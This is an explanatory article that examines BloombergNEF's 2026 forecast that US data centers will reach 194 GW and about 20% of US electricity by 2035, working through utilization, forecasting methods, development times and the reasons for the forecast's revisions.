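# BloombergNEF's forecast that data centers will use 20% of US electricity by 2035

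## How data center electricity is measured and forecast

On July 21, 2026, the research firm BloombergNEF forecast that US data centers will reach 194 gigawatts (GW) of capacity by 2035, 83% more than it had forecast in December 2025. It expects their share of US electricity to rise from 5.9% in 2026 to about 12% in 2030 and about 20% in 2035, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and their storage, network and cooling equipment. Artificial intelligence (AI) accounts for most of the forecast growth.

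BloombergNEF (BNEF) studies the energy transition and the markets around it. It began as New Energy Finance, a supplier of news and data on renewable energy and carbon markets. The financial information company Bloomberg L.P. bought the firm in December 2009, and Bloomberg (2009) described the purchase as part of its plan to develop those markets. BloombergNEF's clients include utilities, oil and gas companies, equipment manufacturers, banks, policy makers and regulators, many of whom have to decide years ahead what to build or finance. Only clients can read the full forecast, so everyone else relies on a short public summary, *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), and on what BloombergNEF's analysts have told the press.

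### Capacity and electricity use

The 194 GW figure is capacity, the most power that data centers can draw at one moment, while the 20% is a share of US electricity use. Power is a rate, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. One GW is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, enough for around 750,000 US homes, according to Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025).

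The 20% is a share of electricity use, which is power multiplied by time. For a whole country the usual unit is the terawatt-hour (TWh), a billion kilowatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a data center that drew one GW without pause would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. Real data centers draw less than their capacity most of the time. Utilization is the average power drawn divided by capacity, and it links the two measures:

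electricity use per year (TWh) = capacity (GW) × utilization × 8.76

A hypothetical data center with 100 MW of capacity and 60% utilization draws 60 MW on average, which comes to about 526 gigawatt-hours (0.53 TWh) over the 8,760 hours in a year. At 80% utilization, the same servers would use about 701 gigawatt-hours, a third more.

Data center utilization is poorly documented. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that data centers use around 50% of the power they request from the grid, because operators keep a lot of spare equipment and take machines down for maintenance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI sites by satellite, estimates that those sites typically use 60–80% of their capacity. The two estimates are closer than they look, because a request to the grid usually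 includes a safety margin above what the facility can draw.

BNEF's earlier forecast, from April 2025, allows a rough calculation of how much of their capacity data centers use. *Power for AI*, by Kou and Limandibhratha, summarizes that forecast. US data centers had almost 35 GW of capacity in 2024 and used 16 gigawatt-hours in an average hour, which is an average draw of 16 GW, so utilization was about 46%. For 2035, BNEF forecast 78 GW of capacity and 49 gigawatt-hours in an average hour, or 63% utilization. Capacity would a little more than double while electricity use would triple, and the difference comes from data centers running closer to their limit.

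The assumed utilization matters just as much when a forecaster converts in the other direction, from energy to capacity. Smith and colleagues forecast that data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030. Dividing by 8.76 gives an average draw of 74 GW, which requires 148 GW of grid connections at their assumed utilization of 50%. If they had assumed 75%, the same electricity would have required only 99 GW, so forecasters who agree on energy can still publish capacity figures that differ by 50%.

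Press accounts often blur the distinction. Utility Dive, for example, reported the 194 GW as "demand", which readers could easily mistake for the power data centers will typically draw. Grid planners also use load factor, which is a site's average draw divided by the highest draw it reaches, rather than by its capacity. If the hypothetical 100 MW site never drew more than 75 MW, its load factor would be 80% and its utilization would still be 60%.

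### Equipment, facility and peak

A figure in GW can refer to the computing equipment alone, the whole facility, or the peak demand that the grid must serve.

Epoch AI used specifications for Nvidia's GB200 systems to calculate how much power a data center draws at full load for each watt used by its AI chips. The other parts of the server, such as ordinary processors and memory, add 0.53 watts. Switches and management computers between the servers add 14% to the resulting 1.53 watts, bringing the power of the computing equipment, known as IT power or IT load, to about 1.74 watts. Cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical system add another 40%, for a facility total of 2.44 watts.

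Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to equipment power. Engineers normally average it over a year, but for capacity the ratio at full load matters, and it is a little higher because cooling systems use the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and 1.4 for other owners. Across the 96 AI data centers in Epoch's database in late 2026, the equipment totaled 15.1 GW and the whole facilities 19.6 GW, or 30% more.

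Grid planners must forecast how much power a data center will draw at its peak, which can be well below what the developer requested. For instance, a company that rents space to several tenants may request enough power for the most power-intensive tenants it can imagine, then fill the building with tenants that use less. The California Energy Commission counts only 67% of the capacity that customers request, according to *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025), a survey of utility practice for the nonprofit Energy Systems Integration Group. That percentage comes from a single utility's records, so it is a rule of thumb.

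OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas could appear in three tables with three different power figures. Epoch AI estimates its computing equipment at 824 MW. With the default ratio of 1.4, the whole facility would draw about 1,150 MW. If the developer asked for a connection of that size and a planner applied California's 67%, the planner would count about 770 MW. Texas has its own rules, so this last figure is only an illustration. The facility figure is also inexact. Epoch chose 147 MW per building after comparing six estimates that ranged from 139 to 190 MW.

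BNEF's public summary does not specify whether its gigawatts measure computing equipment alone or whole facilities. A chart caption in *Power for AI* refers to "IT load", which hints that the firm counts only equipment, but the chart belongs to an earlier forecast and covers only planned projects. If the 194 GW is equipment alone, applying Epoch's ratios of 1.2 to 1.4 gives roughly 233 to 272 GW for whole facilities.

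### Grid operators and grid connections

The electric grid stores little energy, so power plants must match consumption from moment to moment. In much of the United States, a grid operator manages this balance by directing power plants and transmission lines across a region, while local utilities deliver the electricity to customers. PJM is the operator for Washington, D.C., and 13 states, including Virginia, and ERCOT is the operator for most of Texas. When supply runs short, an operator can order utilities to disconnect customers. Nearly half a million people in California lost power this way during a heat wave on August 14 and 15, 2020, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026).

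Operators and utilities also plan ahead because new supply takes years to build. The Bulletin puts the lead time at about four years for a large gas plant and more than ten for an average overhead transmission line. A forecast that is too low leaves too little time to build, and one that is too high can leave customers paying for plants they do not need. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, forecasters in the Pacific Northwest assumed that two decades of 7% annual growth would continue, and a public power agency in Washington State began five nuclear plants based on that forecast. Growth slowed, the agency finished only one plant, and in 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion of its bonds. Some households in the region are still paying for the unfinished reactors.

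A grid connection is the approval and equipment that let a data center draw power from this system. As Wilson and Meyer describe the process, the developer files a request with the utility, which studies what lines and substations the new load would need. The developer then signs a letter of authorization, usually with a financial commitment, so that design and construction can start. A later contract, the electric service agreement, sets the amount of power, the schedule and often a minimum bill. The utility switches the site on only after that agreement is in place.

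Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, has found that cloud companies' data centers take three to five years after switch-on to reach full load, and that buildings with several tenants take five to seven. A data center that opens in 2030 may therefore not use all the power in its contract until well into the 2030s. Some developers build gas-fired plants on site so that they can start before the grid is ready.

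### Three ways to forecast

According to the Bulletin, there is no complete national inventory of data centers and their electricity use, and until recently many utilities did not track data centers as a separate kind of customer. Forecasters therefore lack a firm starting point, so their projections vary widely. The Belfer Center's *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid* cites projections for 2030 that range from about 200 TWh to more than 1,000 TWh. Most projections use one of three methods or a mixture of them.

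A forecaster can start with the pipeline, which is every data center that a company has announced, planned or begun to build but not yet opened. The forecaster estimates what share will be completed and when, then adds the result to existing capacity. Ten projects of one GW each, with a 40% chance apiece, would add four GW to the forecast. BNEF used this method for its base case of 194 GW, with discounts based on developers' past completion rates. Mark Daly, a co-author of the forecast, told Latitude Media that those rates could be "too generous" given today's obstacles to construction. The method typically errs when past completion rates don't apply to new projects, which may be much larger or have less experienced builders.

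Another method is to count chips. Analysts estimate how many AI chips manufacturers will sell, subtract those that owners will retire, and multiply the rest by the power each needs. By Epoch's factor of 2.44, a million chips rated at one kilowatt each would require 2.44 GW of facility capacity. To convert capacity into electricity use, analysts must also estimate how heavily the chips will be used. BNEF used chip sales for its second, higher scenario, which reaches 207 GW in the United States by 2033. Smith and colleagues use a broader version that also covers ordinary servers, storage and network equipment.

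Errors typically come from the sales forecast, which becomes unreliable beyond the six months to two years for which customers have placed orders. Smith and colleagues compared successive editions of the market data they buy and found that analysts had cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half. Part of the cut reflected a change in what counts as one chip. Revenue forecasts rose substantially over the second half of 2025, because manufacturers were moving to fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips. A large error in the number of chips can therefore mean a much smaller error in power. The location of custom chips such as Google's is also uncertain. The data give only a world total for these chips, and Smith and colleagues, lacking better information, assign all of it to the United States in their main case.

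The remaining method is to add up the forecasts that utilities make for their own territories. Utilities have information that outsiders lack, especially about who has signed a contract. But Wilson and Meyer reviewed more than two dozen of these forecasts and found little consistency. Some utilities include only projects under contract, while others include early requests and reduce them by a percentage that may be based on staff judgment.

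The typical error in utilities' forecasts is double counting. London Economics International (2025) notes that a developer has an incentive to request connections in several places for a single data center. Wilson and Meyer found that developers generally do not tell a utility about the other locations, so several utilities may plan for the same building. *2025 Large Load Literature Review* (Frick and Srinivasan, 2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy Grid Strategies that utilities' combined forecast of about 90 GW of data center load in 2030 is likely too high by roughly 25 GW. Stricter rules can reduce the number of requests. After the utility AEP Ohio imposed new requirements on applicants in 2025, its queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW.

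Duplicate plans can also inflate a count of projects if the forecaster fails to spot them. Counting chips avoids this problem because a chip can run in only one place, so it is a useful check on the other two methods. But a chip that has been sold may not have a building or a power supply. BNEF therefore treats its chip scenario as an upper bound and its base case as the forecast of what developers will build.

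## The base case: from announced projects to 194 GW

BNEF's base case covers the data centers the firm considers "likely to materialize", in the words of Utility Dive (2026). The firm and its analysts have publicly described the main steps of the method.

### How BNEF builds the forecast

The forecast starts with BloombergNEF's global database of data centers, which lists the capacity, ownership and status of each site, whether running or in the pipeline. According to *AI and the Power Grid* (2025), analysts added nearly 150 projects in a single year. By July 2026 the US pipeline held more than 70 projects of about one GW or more, the largest of which was 10 GW.

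The analysts then discount the pipeline using developers' past completion rates. How long developers take to plan and build a site helps determine the year each project enters the forecast. The analysts add up the results by year and grid region to get the national total.

Suppose a developer starts planning a one-GW campus in January 2027. If developers have finished 40% of comparable projects and typically take eight years, the campus adds 0.4 GW to the forecast for 2035 and nothing to the forecast for 2030.

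BNEF has not published the build rates, and it is unclear whether the firm uses a single rate or varies it by project size, developer and stage of planning. Outsiders cannot calculate the rate because the public summary gives the pipeline's growth since December 2025 but not its total size. BNEF also does not explain publicly whether it adds an allowance for data centers not yet announced, which could greatly affect the forecast for the 2030s.

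The build rates are probably the weakest step. Mark Daly doubts them because of obstacles that include competition for workers and power equipment, long waits for grid connections and opposition from voters of both parties, according to Latitude Media. A year before the July forecast, BNEF's analysts considered a one-GW project large, so they have few finished examples for judging a campus several times that size. Most of the new capacity is at an early stage with few details available, as the analysts acknowledged in a briefing covered by Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (2026).

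However, BNEF's latest known error was an underestimate. US capacity at the end of 2025 was 16% higher than the firm had forecast. This is only weak evidence about 2035, because near-term forecasts depend mostly on buildings already under construction, while forecasts for the 2030s depend mostly on early-stage proposals, which are much easier to abandon.

Power shortages seem to affect the base case indirectly, through past delays and failures. BNEF attributes the gap between its base case and its chip scenario to energy constraints, yet it separately calculates how much on-site gas the base case would require. If the grid limits construction more than it did in the past, historic build rates would not fully reflect the change.

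### The path to 2035

US data centers had just over 47 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Utility Dive. In the base case, capacity rises to 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026) gives 117 GW for 2030, probably because of rounding.

Developers would therefore add 71 GW in the five years to 2030 and 76 GW in the next five, or about 14 and 15 GW a year. Annual growth would slow from about 20% to about 10%. The forecast requires developers to keep up a very high rate of construction for a decade, but it does not depend on exponential growth continuing into the 2030s.

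The slowdown may partly reflect the method. A count of today's pipeline leaves out data centers that companies will open in 2034 or 2035 but have not yet announced. It also includes early-stage projects that will never open, which raises the total. Without the build rates, it is impossible to tell which effect is larger.

### From 194 GW to 20% of US electricity

BNEF puts data centers' share of US electricity at 5.9% today, about 12% in 2030 and 20% in 2035, but its public summary does not show how it converted gigawatts into these shares. For comparison, all of US industry used 25.7% in 2025, according to Inside Climate News. The calculation below is an independent check based on official projections of total US electricity use.

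For 194 GW of data centers to use 20% of US electricity in 2035, they would have to run at about 54% to 58% of capacity on average, if total electricity use grows as the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) projects. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* projects growth of 0.9% to 1.6% a year through 2050, depending on the scenario. The country used 4,195 TWh in 2025, so ten years of growth at those rates gives about 4,590 to 4,920 TWh in 2035. Twenty percent of that is roughly 920 to 980 TWh, compared with about 1,700 TWh if the data centers ran at full capacity all year (194 GW × 8,760 hours).

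This range is probably too low, because it applies BNEF's share to an EIA total that assumes much slower growth in data centers. Even in the EIA's scenario with the highest data center demand, servers use 818 TWh in 2050. That figure leaves out cooling, but it is still well below what BNEF's 20% implies for 2035.

A better approach is to treat data centers separately from everything else. If data centers use 20% of the total, everything else uses 80%, so data centers use a quarter as much as everything else:

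data center use = other use × 0.20 ÷ 0.80

Data centers used 5.9% of US electricity in 2025, and homes, factories and other customers used the remaining 3,950 TWh or so. If those customers' use stays flat until 2035, a 20% share for data centers would be about 990 TWh, which implies 58% utilization of the 194 GW. If it grows by 0.9% a year, a 20% share would be about 1,080 TWh, which implies 64% utilization.

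The same arithmetic puts data centers' current utilization at around 60%. Today's 47 GW would use 412 TWh a year at full capacity, and data centers' 5.9% share of 4,195 TWh is about 248 TWh. The table applies both approaches to 2030 and 2035, and its ranges run from the lowest result to the highest.

| Year | Capacity | Share of US electricity | Use at full capacity | Implied actual use | Implied utilization |
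|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 47 GW | 5.9% | 412 TWh | 248 TWh | 60% |
| 2030 | 118 GW | about 12% | 1,034 TWh | 526–563 TWh | 51–54% |
| 2035 | 194 GW | about 20% | 1,699 TWh | 918–1,079 TWh | 54–64% |

These figures are approximate. The 5.9% is BNEF's estimate for "today" (July 2026), while the 47 GW is from the end of 2025. Data centers that open partway through a year also use electricity for only part of that year.

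BNEF's own assumptions about utilization are a little higher. In its December 2025 forecast, the firm expected average utilization to rise from 59% to 69% by 2035, mainly because of the growth of AI, which keeps machines busier than most other computing does, according to TechCrunch's *Data center energy demand forecasted to soar nearly 300% through 2035* (2025). The 59% is close to the 60% calculated above for 2025. At 69%, 194 GW would use about 1,170 TWh in 2035. That would be 23% of US electricity if other use doesn't grow, or 21% if it grows 0.9% a year.

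There is a similar gap in 2030. In January 2026, BNEF expected data centers to use around 400 TWh in 2030, according to Energy Connects' *AI and Affordability Dominate First Day of BloombergNEF Energy Summit* (2026). Its forecast for 2030 capacity was then about 78 GW, which implies utilization of about 59%. Applying that rate to the new figure of 118 GW gives around 610 TWh, or about 13% of US electricity, slightly more than the 12% BNEF published.

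BNEF may expect other customers to use more electricity than assumed here, which would lower data centers' share. It may also have assumed lower utilization, perhaps because so many data centers will be new and still filling up. Either way, the 20% is a reasonable conversion of 194 GW and may even be slightly low. There is more reason to doubt that developers will build the 194 GW.

BNEF's 194 GW probably covers whole facilities, not just computing equipment. If it covered equipment alone, and cooling and other losses added 30%, data centers running at 69% utilization would use about 1,520 TWh. That is 26% to 28% of US electricity, far above BNEF's 20%. The 194 GW could still be equipment alone if BNEF leaves cooling out of its conversion to TWh or has sharply cut its assumed utilization.

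BNEF's later global forecast is consistent with this estimate of US use. *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), published in November, forecasts that data centers worldwide will use 2,354 TWh in 2035. The 918 to 1,079 TWh calculated here would be 39% to 46% of that total.

### Who will build the data centers

In July 2026 BloombergNEF separated hyperscalers from other developers in its forecast for the first time. It expects hyperscalers' capacity to triple to 57 GW by 2035 and other developers' capacity to grow nearly fivefold to 138 GW. The two figures add up to 195 GW, not the forecast's 194 GW, presumably because of rounding.

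They also fit today's total. A third of 57 GW is 19 GW, and a little over a fifth of 138 GW is about 28 GW, for a total of 47 GW. Hyperscalers therefore own about 40% of US capacity now, close to the 42% that Kou and Limandibhratha reported in April 2025. By 2035 their share would fall to 29%, because other developers would account for about three quarters of the growth.

This makes the forecast depend heavily on companies other than the four hyperscalers, including many that have never built a data center. Hyperscalers will not necessarily use a smaller share of the country's computing power, because they also rent data centers from other companies. A building that Microsoft leases from a specialist developer would presumably count toward the 138 GW. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could together spend $700 billion in 2026, according to Latitude Media, so their demand may well support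 many projects they do not own.

### How much of the capacity is for AI

BNEF expects AI training and inference to take up "more than half" of US data center capacity, according to its public summary. Training creates an AI model from large amounts of data, and inference runs the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Tom's Hardware, reporting on the same forecast, put the AI share at "nearly half". BNEF's summary is the more direct source, but it gives no year for its figure, so the two figures may refer to different dates or count different facilities.

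Both descriptions put AI's share well above the firm's December 2025 forecast, in which it grew from roughly 12% of capacity to nearly 40% by 2035, as Energy Connects reported. If AI goes from 12% of today's 47 GW to half of the 194 GW, its capacity would grow from about 6 GW to 97 GW. That increase of about 91 GW would be 62% of the 147 GW of total growth.

That leaves 56 GW of growth that BNEF doesn't classify as AI, enough to more than double the capacity of non-AI data centers. BNEF's next largest category after AI is colocation, in which a data center's owner rents space and power to tenants who install their own computers. Those tenants can run AI, so the true AI share could be higher than BNEF's figure.

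### Development times

BNEF divides development into preconstruction (securing land, power and permits) and construction. In April 2025 it published one average for all developers, and in July 2026 it published separate figures for hyperscalers and others. The summary gives only the total and preconstruction times for each group, so the table's 2026 construction times were calculated by subtracting preconstruction time from the total.

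| Developers | Preconstruction | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, April 2025 | 4.8 years | 2.4 years | 7.2 years |
| Hyperscalers, July 2026 | 3 years | 2.3 years | 5.3 years |
| Others, July 2026 | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |

Hyperscalers finish projects about three years sooner than other developers, almost entirely because they start construction sooner. Their construction phase is only about five months shorter.

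A shorter development time raises the forecast for a given year because more projects can finish by then. For example, a data center that begins preconstruction in January 2029 would open in early 2036 if development takes 7.2 years, too late to count toward the 2035 total. If development takes 5.3 years, it would open in spring 2034 and count in full, even though its planned capacity is the same.

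In the base case, developers add about 15 GW a year in the early 2030s. If every project opened a year early, the 2035 total would rise from 194 GW to about 209 GW, while a year's delay across all projects would lower it to about 179 GW.

BNEF says development times are getting shorter and that this affects its forecast, but its published averages do not show a clear improvement. Hyperscalers own about 40% of today's capacity. Weighting the new figures for hyperscalers and other developers by their shares of capacity gives an average of 7.2 years, the same as in April 2025. BNEF may weight its averages differently, and both groups may have become faster since then. But other developers account for most of the planned growth, so the average could rise even if every company speeds up.

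In early 2026, developers were trying to save time by building their own power plants or placing data centers beside new generation. Helen Kou, BNEF's head of US power research, told Latitude Media that delays from local opposition were canceling out those gains overall (*Are creative power deals actually speeding up development*, 2026).

The development times are hardest to reconcile with the forecast for 2030. If development takes 8.4 years, a developer other than a hyperscaler would have had to begin by August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT set off the current boom, to open a data center by the end of 2030. Even a hyperscaler would have had to begin by September 2025. Yet BNEF says projects added to the pipeline since December 2025 are the main reason it now expects more capacity by 2030.

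Both can be true if companies announce projects after years of private preparation, or if the newest projects move much faster than average. On-site gas could also shorten the preconstruction phase by removing the wait for a grid connection. The 118 GW forecast for 2030 therefore requires many developers to finish faster than the averages BNEF has published. The 2035 forecast leaves more time. At its usual pace, a hyperscaler can begin as late as September 2030 and still open by the end of 2035, while other developers must begin by about August 2027.

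## Why the forecast rose 83% in seven months

In 15 months, BNEF published three forecasts of US data center capacity in 2035. The first, published on April 15, 2025, was 78 GW. The second, on December 1, 2025, was 106 GW, an increase of 36%. The third, on July 21, 2026, was 194 GW, a further increase of 83%.

| Forecast | Capacity in 2030 | Capacity in 2035 | Share of US electricity in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
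| April 2025 | about 64 GW | 78 GW | 8.6% |
| December 2025 | about 78 GW | 106 GW | about 12% (calculated below) |
| July 2026 | 118 GW | 194 GW | about 20% |

The two older figures for 2030 are calculated from percentage increases. In July, BNEF said 118 GW was 52% above its December forecast, so the December forecast was about 78 GW. *U.S. Data Centers May Need Even More Power*, a summary by the National Association of Manufacturers, reports that the December forecast was 21% above April's, so April's was about 64 GW.

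Each revision moved the expected growth about five years earlier. In April, BNEF forecast 78 GW for 2035, and in December it forecast the same amount for 2030. Its July forecast for 2030 is higher than its December forecast for 2035.

### The April and December 2025 forecasts

BNEF called its April forecast "relatively conservative". Kou and Limandibhratha explained that they expected developers to need years to secure land, power and permits, and that they did not doubt the market for AI. Latitude Media reported at the time that waits for a grid connection could extend the usual seven-year timeline in crowded places such as Virginia. BNEF also thought more efficient training might slow the growth in power demand, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models had matched American ones on some measures while using much less power.

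The December increase came mainly from early-stage projects, Energy Connects reported. Nearly a quarter of the projects BloombergNEF had added over the previous year exceeded 500 MW, more than double the share a year earlier. Only 10% of existing data centers exceeded 50 MW, according to Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025). Developers had committed to twice as many projects by early 2025 as by early 2024, but many were not yet under construction.

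Observers disagreed about whether 106 GW was high. Utility Dive called it one of the more aggressive estimates to date, while Axios called it conservative compared with estimates from Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and others. In *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought*, Marshall (2025) found the increase notable partly because BNEF tends to be more cautious than the federal government and other analysts. Some of the July revision may therefore reflect BNEF catching up with less cautious forecasters.

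### The causes of the July revision

BloombergNEF names growth in the pipeline as the biggest of several reasons for the July increase, but its public summary does not break down the 88 GW by cause. The capacity of announced US projects had grown by 101 GW since December. Nathalie Limandibhratha, a BNEF analyst, told Utility Dive that the firm had added about 100 GW "in the last year". The two statements agree if nearly all of the year's growth came after the December forecast, or if that forecast used data from some months earlier.

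New announcements probably do not explain the whole increase. In December, BNEF expected developers to add about 65 GW between the end of 2025 and 2035. In July it expected 147 GW, which is 82 GW more. If the 101 GW of new projects explained all 82 GW, BNEF would be expecting about 81% of their capacity to open by 2035, a very high share for projects that are mostly at an early stage.

If BNEF instead counted half of the new capacity, about 51 GW, another 31 GW or so would have to come from changes in how it treats the rest of the pipeline. Shorter development times are one such change, and BNEF may also have raised its completion rates. This inference is rough because the 101 GW could be a net figure. If BNEF first subtracted projects that had opened or failed, developers announced more than 101 GW and the implied completion rate is below 81%.

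Much of the pipeline's growth comes from very large projects. More than 70 projects are about one GW or larger, and they total at least 70 GW. One 10 GW campus equals about a tenth of the 101 GW increase. Limandibhratha said projects of this size were "ballooning" the pipeline.

Large projects also make the forecast less reliable, because a completion rate works best as an average over many projects. Suppose that developers announce 100 GW and that each project has a 40% chance of opening. The expected total is 40 GW whatever the size of the projects. The typical error from chance alone (the standard deviation) does depend on size:

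typical error = project size × √(number of projects × 0.4 × 0.6)

For 1,000 projects of 100 MW, the typical error is about 1.5 GW. For ten projects of 10 GW, it is about 15 GW.

The formula assumes that each project succeeds or fails as a whole and independently of the others. In practice, developers build large campuses in phases, so a campus can be partly finished. For example, Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, announced a 1.2 GW site whose first phase is 50 MW. Phasing reduces the error, but shared risks such as a fall in AI spending increase it, because many projects would fail together.

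The remaining cause is that BNEF underestimated existing capacity. Actual capacity at the end of 2025 was 47 GW, 16% above the forecast, which implies a forecast of about 41 GW. Almost every region exceeded its forecast, Texas by the most.

BNEF probably means its December 2025 forecast, since it uses that edition for its other comparisons. If so, that forecast was about 6 GW too low for a date only a month away. Developers could hardly have started and finished that much in a month, so BNEF had probably missed some data centers or expected them to open later. 451 Research, part of S&P Global, also forecast too little demand. In June 2025 it predicted that data centers would need 58 GW from the grid by the end of the year, but they needed about 64.4 GW, according to S&P Global (2026).

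The correction explains only a small part of the 88 GW revision. If BNEF had changed nothing else, the 2035 total would have risen by the same 6 GW. Even if BNEF had also raised every later year by 16%, the 2035 total would have risen by only 17 GW, about a fifth of the revision.

### How much of the increase falls after 2030

More than half of the increase comes from construction after 2030. The table splits each forecast for 2035 into the capacity that existed at the end of 2025 and the capacity that developers would add in 2026–2030 and in 2031–2035.

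| | December 2025 forecast | July 2026 forecast | Increase | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at the end of 2025 | 41 GW | 47 GW | 6 GW | 7% |
| Added 2026–2030 | 37 GW | 71 GW | 34 GW | 39% |
| Added 2031–2035 | 28 GW | 76 GW | 48 GW | 55% |
| Total in 2035 | 106 GW | 194 GW | 88 GW | 100% |

The change is even larger since April 2025, when BNEF expected developers to add only 14 GW in the early 2030s, less than a fifth of the 76 GW it expects now.

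Part of this increase was predictable from the method. In both 2025 forecasts, construction slowed after 2030, probably in part because the pipeline did not yet include many later projects. As companies announce those projects, the forecast rises even if the market is no stronger. But this effect accounts for only 9 GW of the 88 GW increase. If BNEF had assumed in December that developers would keep adding 37 GW every five years, its 2035 figure would have been 115 GW instead of 106 GW.

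The rest of the post-2030 increase depends on projects that can still change or be canceled. Tom's Hardware noted that the July revision reflects facilities entering the pipeline, not capacity under construction. If BNEF's new figure of 118 GW for 2030 is right, but growth over the next five years is only the 28 GW forecast in December, the 2035 total would be 146 GW. That is 38% above the December forecast for 2035 and 48 GW below the July one.

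### The starting share and assumed utilization

BNEF also raised its estimate of how much electricity data centers already use. In April 2025 it estimated their share of US electricity at 3.5%, and in July 2026 at 5.9%, an increase of 69%. Over roughly the same period, its figure for capacity rose by only 35%, from 34.7 GW at the end of 2024 to 47 GW at the end of 2025. Total US electricity use did not fall, so BNEF must now assume that each gigawatt of data centers uses more electricity.

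In the April forecast, data centers drew 16 GW on average, or 46% of their capacity. At that rate, 47 GW of capacity would use about 190 TWh a year, which is 4.5% of the 4,195 TWh that the country used in 2025. Growth in capacity therefore explains about 1 percentage point of the 2.4-point rise. The other 1.4 points correspond to the higher utilization of around 60% calculated earlier. If the 5.9% refers to mid-2026, when capacity would have been about 54 GW at the forecast pace, the implied utilization is just over 50%, still higher than in the April forecast.

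BNEF seems to have made this change in its December forecast, which started from 59% utilization instead of April's 46%. At 59% utilization, 41 GW of capacity would use about 5% of US electricity. The corrected capacity of 47 GW would use 5.8%, almost exactly the share that BNEF published in July. The starting share therefore probably rose in two steps, first because BNEF assumed higher utilization and then because it counted existing data centers more accurately.

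AI alone cannot explain the jump in average utilization from 46% to 59%. In December, BNEF put AI at roughly 12% of capacity. Even if all of that capacity had been new and run at full power, while everything else stayed at 46%, the average would have reached about 52%. BNEF must also have changed its estimate for other data centers or the way it measures utilization. These are inferences from published totals, and BNEF does not discuss the change in its public summaries.

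Nearly all of the rise in data centers' forecast 2035 share, from 8.6% to 20%, comes from additional capacity rather than higher utilization. In April 2025, BNEF expected data centers to use about 429 TWh in 2035, or 8.6% of US electricity, which implies a national total of about 4,990 TWh and 4,560 TWh for all other customers. If BNEF still expects those customers to use 4,560 TWh, a 20% share for data centers is about 1,140 TWh, and 194 GW of data centers would have to run at 67% of capacity to use that much. At the 63% that BNEF assumed for 2035 in April, the share would still be 19%.

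That 67% is higher than the 54–64% calculated earlier from official projections and close to the 69% BNEF assumed in December. The difference comes from other customers' electricity use, which would grow by about 1.4% a year under BNEF's April assumptions. Under the same assumptions and 69% utilization, the December forecast of 106 GW gives the share of about 12% in the first table.

### Whether new announcements justify a higher forecast

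A company can announce a data center at little cost, so a larger pipeline does not by itself mean that developers will build more. Many announcements are speculative, and some duplicate others, a problem that also inflates utilities' forecasts.

*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes several speculative projects from the database of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers through local filings and satellite images. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus, with the first 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images showed no sign of construction. APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas in June 2025 and planned to open the first phase in early 2026, but was still looking for a data center developer and customers.

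BNEF's count leaves out many such proposals. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, requests in US utilities' queues grew from over 500 GW in December 2025 to over 1,000 GW in June 2026, and the vast majority were highly speculative. BNEF's pipeline grew by only 101 GW over a similar period. A database that lists each site and its owner can also catch some duplicates that separate utilities would miss. It helps less when a developer announces two sites but intends to build only one.

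BNEF's response to the remaining doubt is that it discounts the pipeline based on past completion rates, which is a reasonable but limited defense. At a completion rate of 40%, another 101 GW of announcements should still lead to about 40 GW of data centers.

But if developers finish only 20% of the new capacity, it adds about 20 GW. Past completion rates come from projects old enough to have opened or failed. Since development takes about seven years on average, many of those projects began before the AI boom, when fewer newcomers were announcing campuses. BloombergNEF found that 52 of the 100 largest US projects, with 87 GW of capacity, belong to companies that have never built a data center.

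BloombergNEF cites a drop in AEP Ohio's queue after the utility tightened its requirements. The drop suggests that many proposals are not serious. It does not mean that developers will abandon half of BloombergNEF's pipeline, because a utility's queue includes many requests that never become public projects.

Projects close to completion are much more dependable. Over the six months to June 2026, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for colocation. Several news outlets had reported early in the year that half of the US capacity due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation, but Knuhtsen and colleagues explain that most cancellations affect early-stage projects, which SemiAnalysis had already left out of its forecast. SemiAnalysis sells this data and has an interest in defending it, but the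 explanation fits what happened in 2025, when more capacity opened than BNEF expected.

New announcements therefore justify raising the forecast, though probably by a smaller percentage than the pipeline grew. The justification is weakest for the 48 GW that BNEF added for the years after 2030, because nearly all of it must come from early-stage projects, which developers cancel most often.

### The global forecast and later updates

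In April 2025, BNEF expected data centers worldwide to use 1,200 TWh in 2035. In November 2026, it nearly doubled that forecast to 2,354 TWh, or 7% of the world's electricity, according to BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026).

The United States probably accounts for more than half of the increase in the global forecast. The estimate above of about 1,140 TWh for US data centers in 2035 is some 710 TWh higher than the April 2025 forecast for the US, while the global forecast rose by 1,154 TWh. The forecast for the rest of the world would then have risen 57%, from about 770 TWh to 1,210 TWh. If the US estimate is too high, the increase elsewhere was larger.

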